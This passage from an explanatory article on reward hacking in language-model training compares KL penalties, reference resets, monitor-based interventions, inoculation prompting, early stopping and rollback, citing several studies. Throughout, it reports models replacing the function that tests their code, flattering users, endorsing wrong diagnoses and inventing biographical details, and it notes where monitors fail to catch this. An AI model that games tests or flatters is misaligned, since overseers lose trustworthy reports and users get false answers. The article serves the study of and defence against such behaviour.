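If π* becomes the next reference, the next round multiplies it by the same factor again. After k rounds, the best policy is the one a single round would produce with a penalty of β/k. In the bell-curve case, if the reward rises by 1 per standard deviation and β is 5, each round shifts the curve by 0.2 standard deviations. Twenty rounds shift it by 4, the same as one round with β at 0.25.

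When Ackermann and colleagues compared the two methods, resets often did better, even though by this reasoning they should lead to more reward hacking. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. For the summaries, the judge was a reward model that had also supplied the preference labels for training. For the general instructions, it was GPT-4.1 Nano.

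| Task and model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets moves the model to a region where small changes hardly affect the reward and the reward is more accurate. Lowering β from the start didn't work as well, so the formula can't be the full explanation. However, they used a penalty several times stronger with resets than without, and reset the reference only every few hundred steps. The results suggest that a few resets with a strong penalty can be safe, but they don't show what happens after a hundred resets.

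A penalty for moving away from the original model protects against a bad reward, but it also limits how much the model learns from a good one. The same researchers measured both effects on school maths problems. When a language model graded the answers, a Qwen 1.5B model trained without the penalty learned to score well with the grader while its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. But when a reliable rule checked the answers, a smaller Qwen model reached 52.1% without the penalty and only 44.2% with it. The penalty also takes extra computing because the original model has to process every answer, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes.

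A measure of distance also doesn't distinguish a good change from a bad one. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice. They tried four existing methods for teaching only the wanted trait. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts did worst overall, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each task.

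### Making the shortcut pay less

Another approach leaves the agent free to change but removes the reward for changing in the wrong direction. Metoyer's penalty of 0.1 per button press returned the agent to its task. Button presses are easy to count, but to penalise flattery or a faked test, trainers need a monitor that recognises it.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared such monitors while training Qwen3-4B in three settings, with ten runs of each version. In the coding setting, the model could replace the function that tested its solutions. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in reward hacking. Most runs still did when a monitor subtracted reward for suspected hacks, whether the monitor was another language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With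 a Qwen model as the monitor, the trained models solved 12.7% of test problems, barely more than before training. With the stronger GLM 5.1, they hacked less and solved 19.4%.

The other two settings are closer to a slide, because hacking built up progressively. In one, the model gave medical advice and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could earn more by adding details that were false. Wong and colleagues made the monitors flag more answers, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or dropped the answers that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. Compared with no monitor, the results were:

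| Setting and monitor | Change in hacking | Change in task performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice, probe | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Medical advice, judge | −23.2 points | None |
| Biographies, probe | −9 points | Similar to the simpler monitor |
| Biographies, judge | −86.2 points | Similar to the simpler monitor |

Both medical monitors brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

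Dropping bad examples from training does not always stop a slide. In the coding setting, Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every successful hack, but four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They had left in answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, so training kept rewarding the replacement. A reviewer might have left them in too, since the code was correct.

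Easier problems helped even without a monitor. On the easiest set, six of ten runs ended in hacking, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average than on the hardest set. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a hack gains most when honest attempts fail. But in Deng and colleagues' runs, putting easy problems first without removing the hard ones made hacking start earlier.

Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from a shortcut without removing the reward. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) added a line to the training prompts asking for the bad behaviour, such as code that works only on the tests provided. The model can then treat the behaviour as following an instruction, and shows it much less once the instruction is gone. This worked in four settings, with little loss of the skills the training was meant to teach. In *Countdown-Code*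 (2026), two Qwen models hacked in nearly every training attempt while the prompt contained the extra line, and almost never after the researchers removed it.

Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6, according to Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. It has several known side effects, most of which Riché and colleagues list:

- It works poorly if a prompt can't bring out the behaviour before training.
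- In reinforcement learning, the prompt can push the model to try more bad strategies.
- It can suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones.
- The behaviour can come back when a later prompt resembles the training prompt.

The last worry may be the most serious. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the behaviour back, even if it meant the opposite. Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type. When users typed the English version, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after a standard form of inoculation, compared with at most 8% after theirs, but their method failed on sycophancy. Another worry has little evidence behind it so far. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that inoculated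 models gave slightly more harmful answers on a safety test, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The bigger difficulty with a slide is that someone has to describe the behaviour in advance. Naming a habit made up of many sensible omissions is much harder than writing "you may overwrite the tests". A model that hacks in nearly every training attempt also gets little practice at the real task.

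### Going back

Trainers can also stop before the decline, or return to a checkpoint from before it. Small errors in timing matter little when the decline is smooth. On the earlier curve of true reward against distance, stopping one unit too early or too late leaves true reward only 0.1 below its peak. But the trainer needs a measure of true reward to find the peak. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths runs with a language model as judge, the judge's score kept climbing after real accuracy had peaked.

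The best moment to stop also depends on which problems the trainer tracks. In another run, accuracy on the hardest category of problems peaked at 15.2% at step 250 and fell to 13.9% by step 750, while accuracy on the easiest category didn't peak until step 500. Stopping at step 250 would have avoided the decline on the hardest problems but given up later gains on the easiest. Accuracy on the hardest problems reached 16.2% with a method that steers training away from regions where the reward changes sharply.

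Rollback means restoring an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days. That was fairly easy because the flattery arrived in one release. After a slow slide, it's unclear which version to restore. In one of Wang and colleagues' trials, an AI agent placed the start of a shortcut more than 500 steps too late. Restoring the checkpoint just before that point would have kept the shortcut. Removing it would have meant going back to its true start and losing everything useful the model had learned since.

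Retraining with the same reward may well produce the same result. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three runs that had ended in hacking, then repeated those runs from the start with the probe as a monitor. None of the repeated runs ended in hacking, but the team considers this method too expensive for most commercial training.

Repairing the latest model with more training may hide a problem that a rollback would remove. Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of repair on models that had learned to write insecure code and had become misaligned more broadly. After up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. The bad training data was deliberate, so the experiment didn't test a gradual slide.

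Restoring a model also doesn't undo all its effects, such as the raised profit target in a gambling agent's notes or the accounts people followed because of X's algorithm.

### Who has to notice

Early stopping and rollback both depend on someone noticing the slide, and rollback also depends on knowing roughly when it began. A monitor that adjusts the reward can detect the slide automatically, but only if it can recognise the shortcut in a single answer, which is difficult when each step looks acceptable.

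A penalty tied to a frozen reference, a fixed penalty per press and a set of easier problems all work even if nobody notices the slide. Inoculation does too, if someone foresaw the behaviour. A fence doesn't require anyone to recognise a slide, but someone has to see that the agent has reached the limit and refuse to move it.

Remedies that work in the background can disappear without anyone noticing, because resetting the reference or raising the limit on skipped tests from eight to twelve can itself be a comfort choice.
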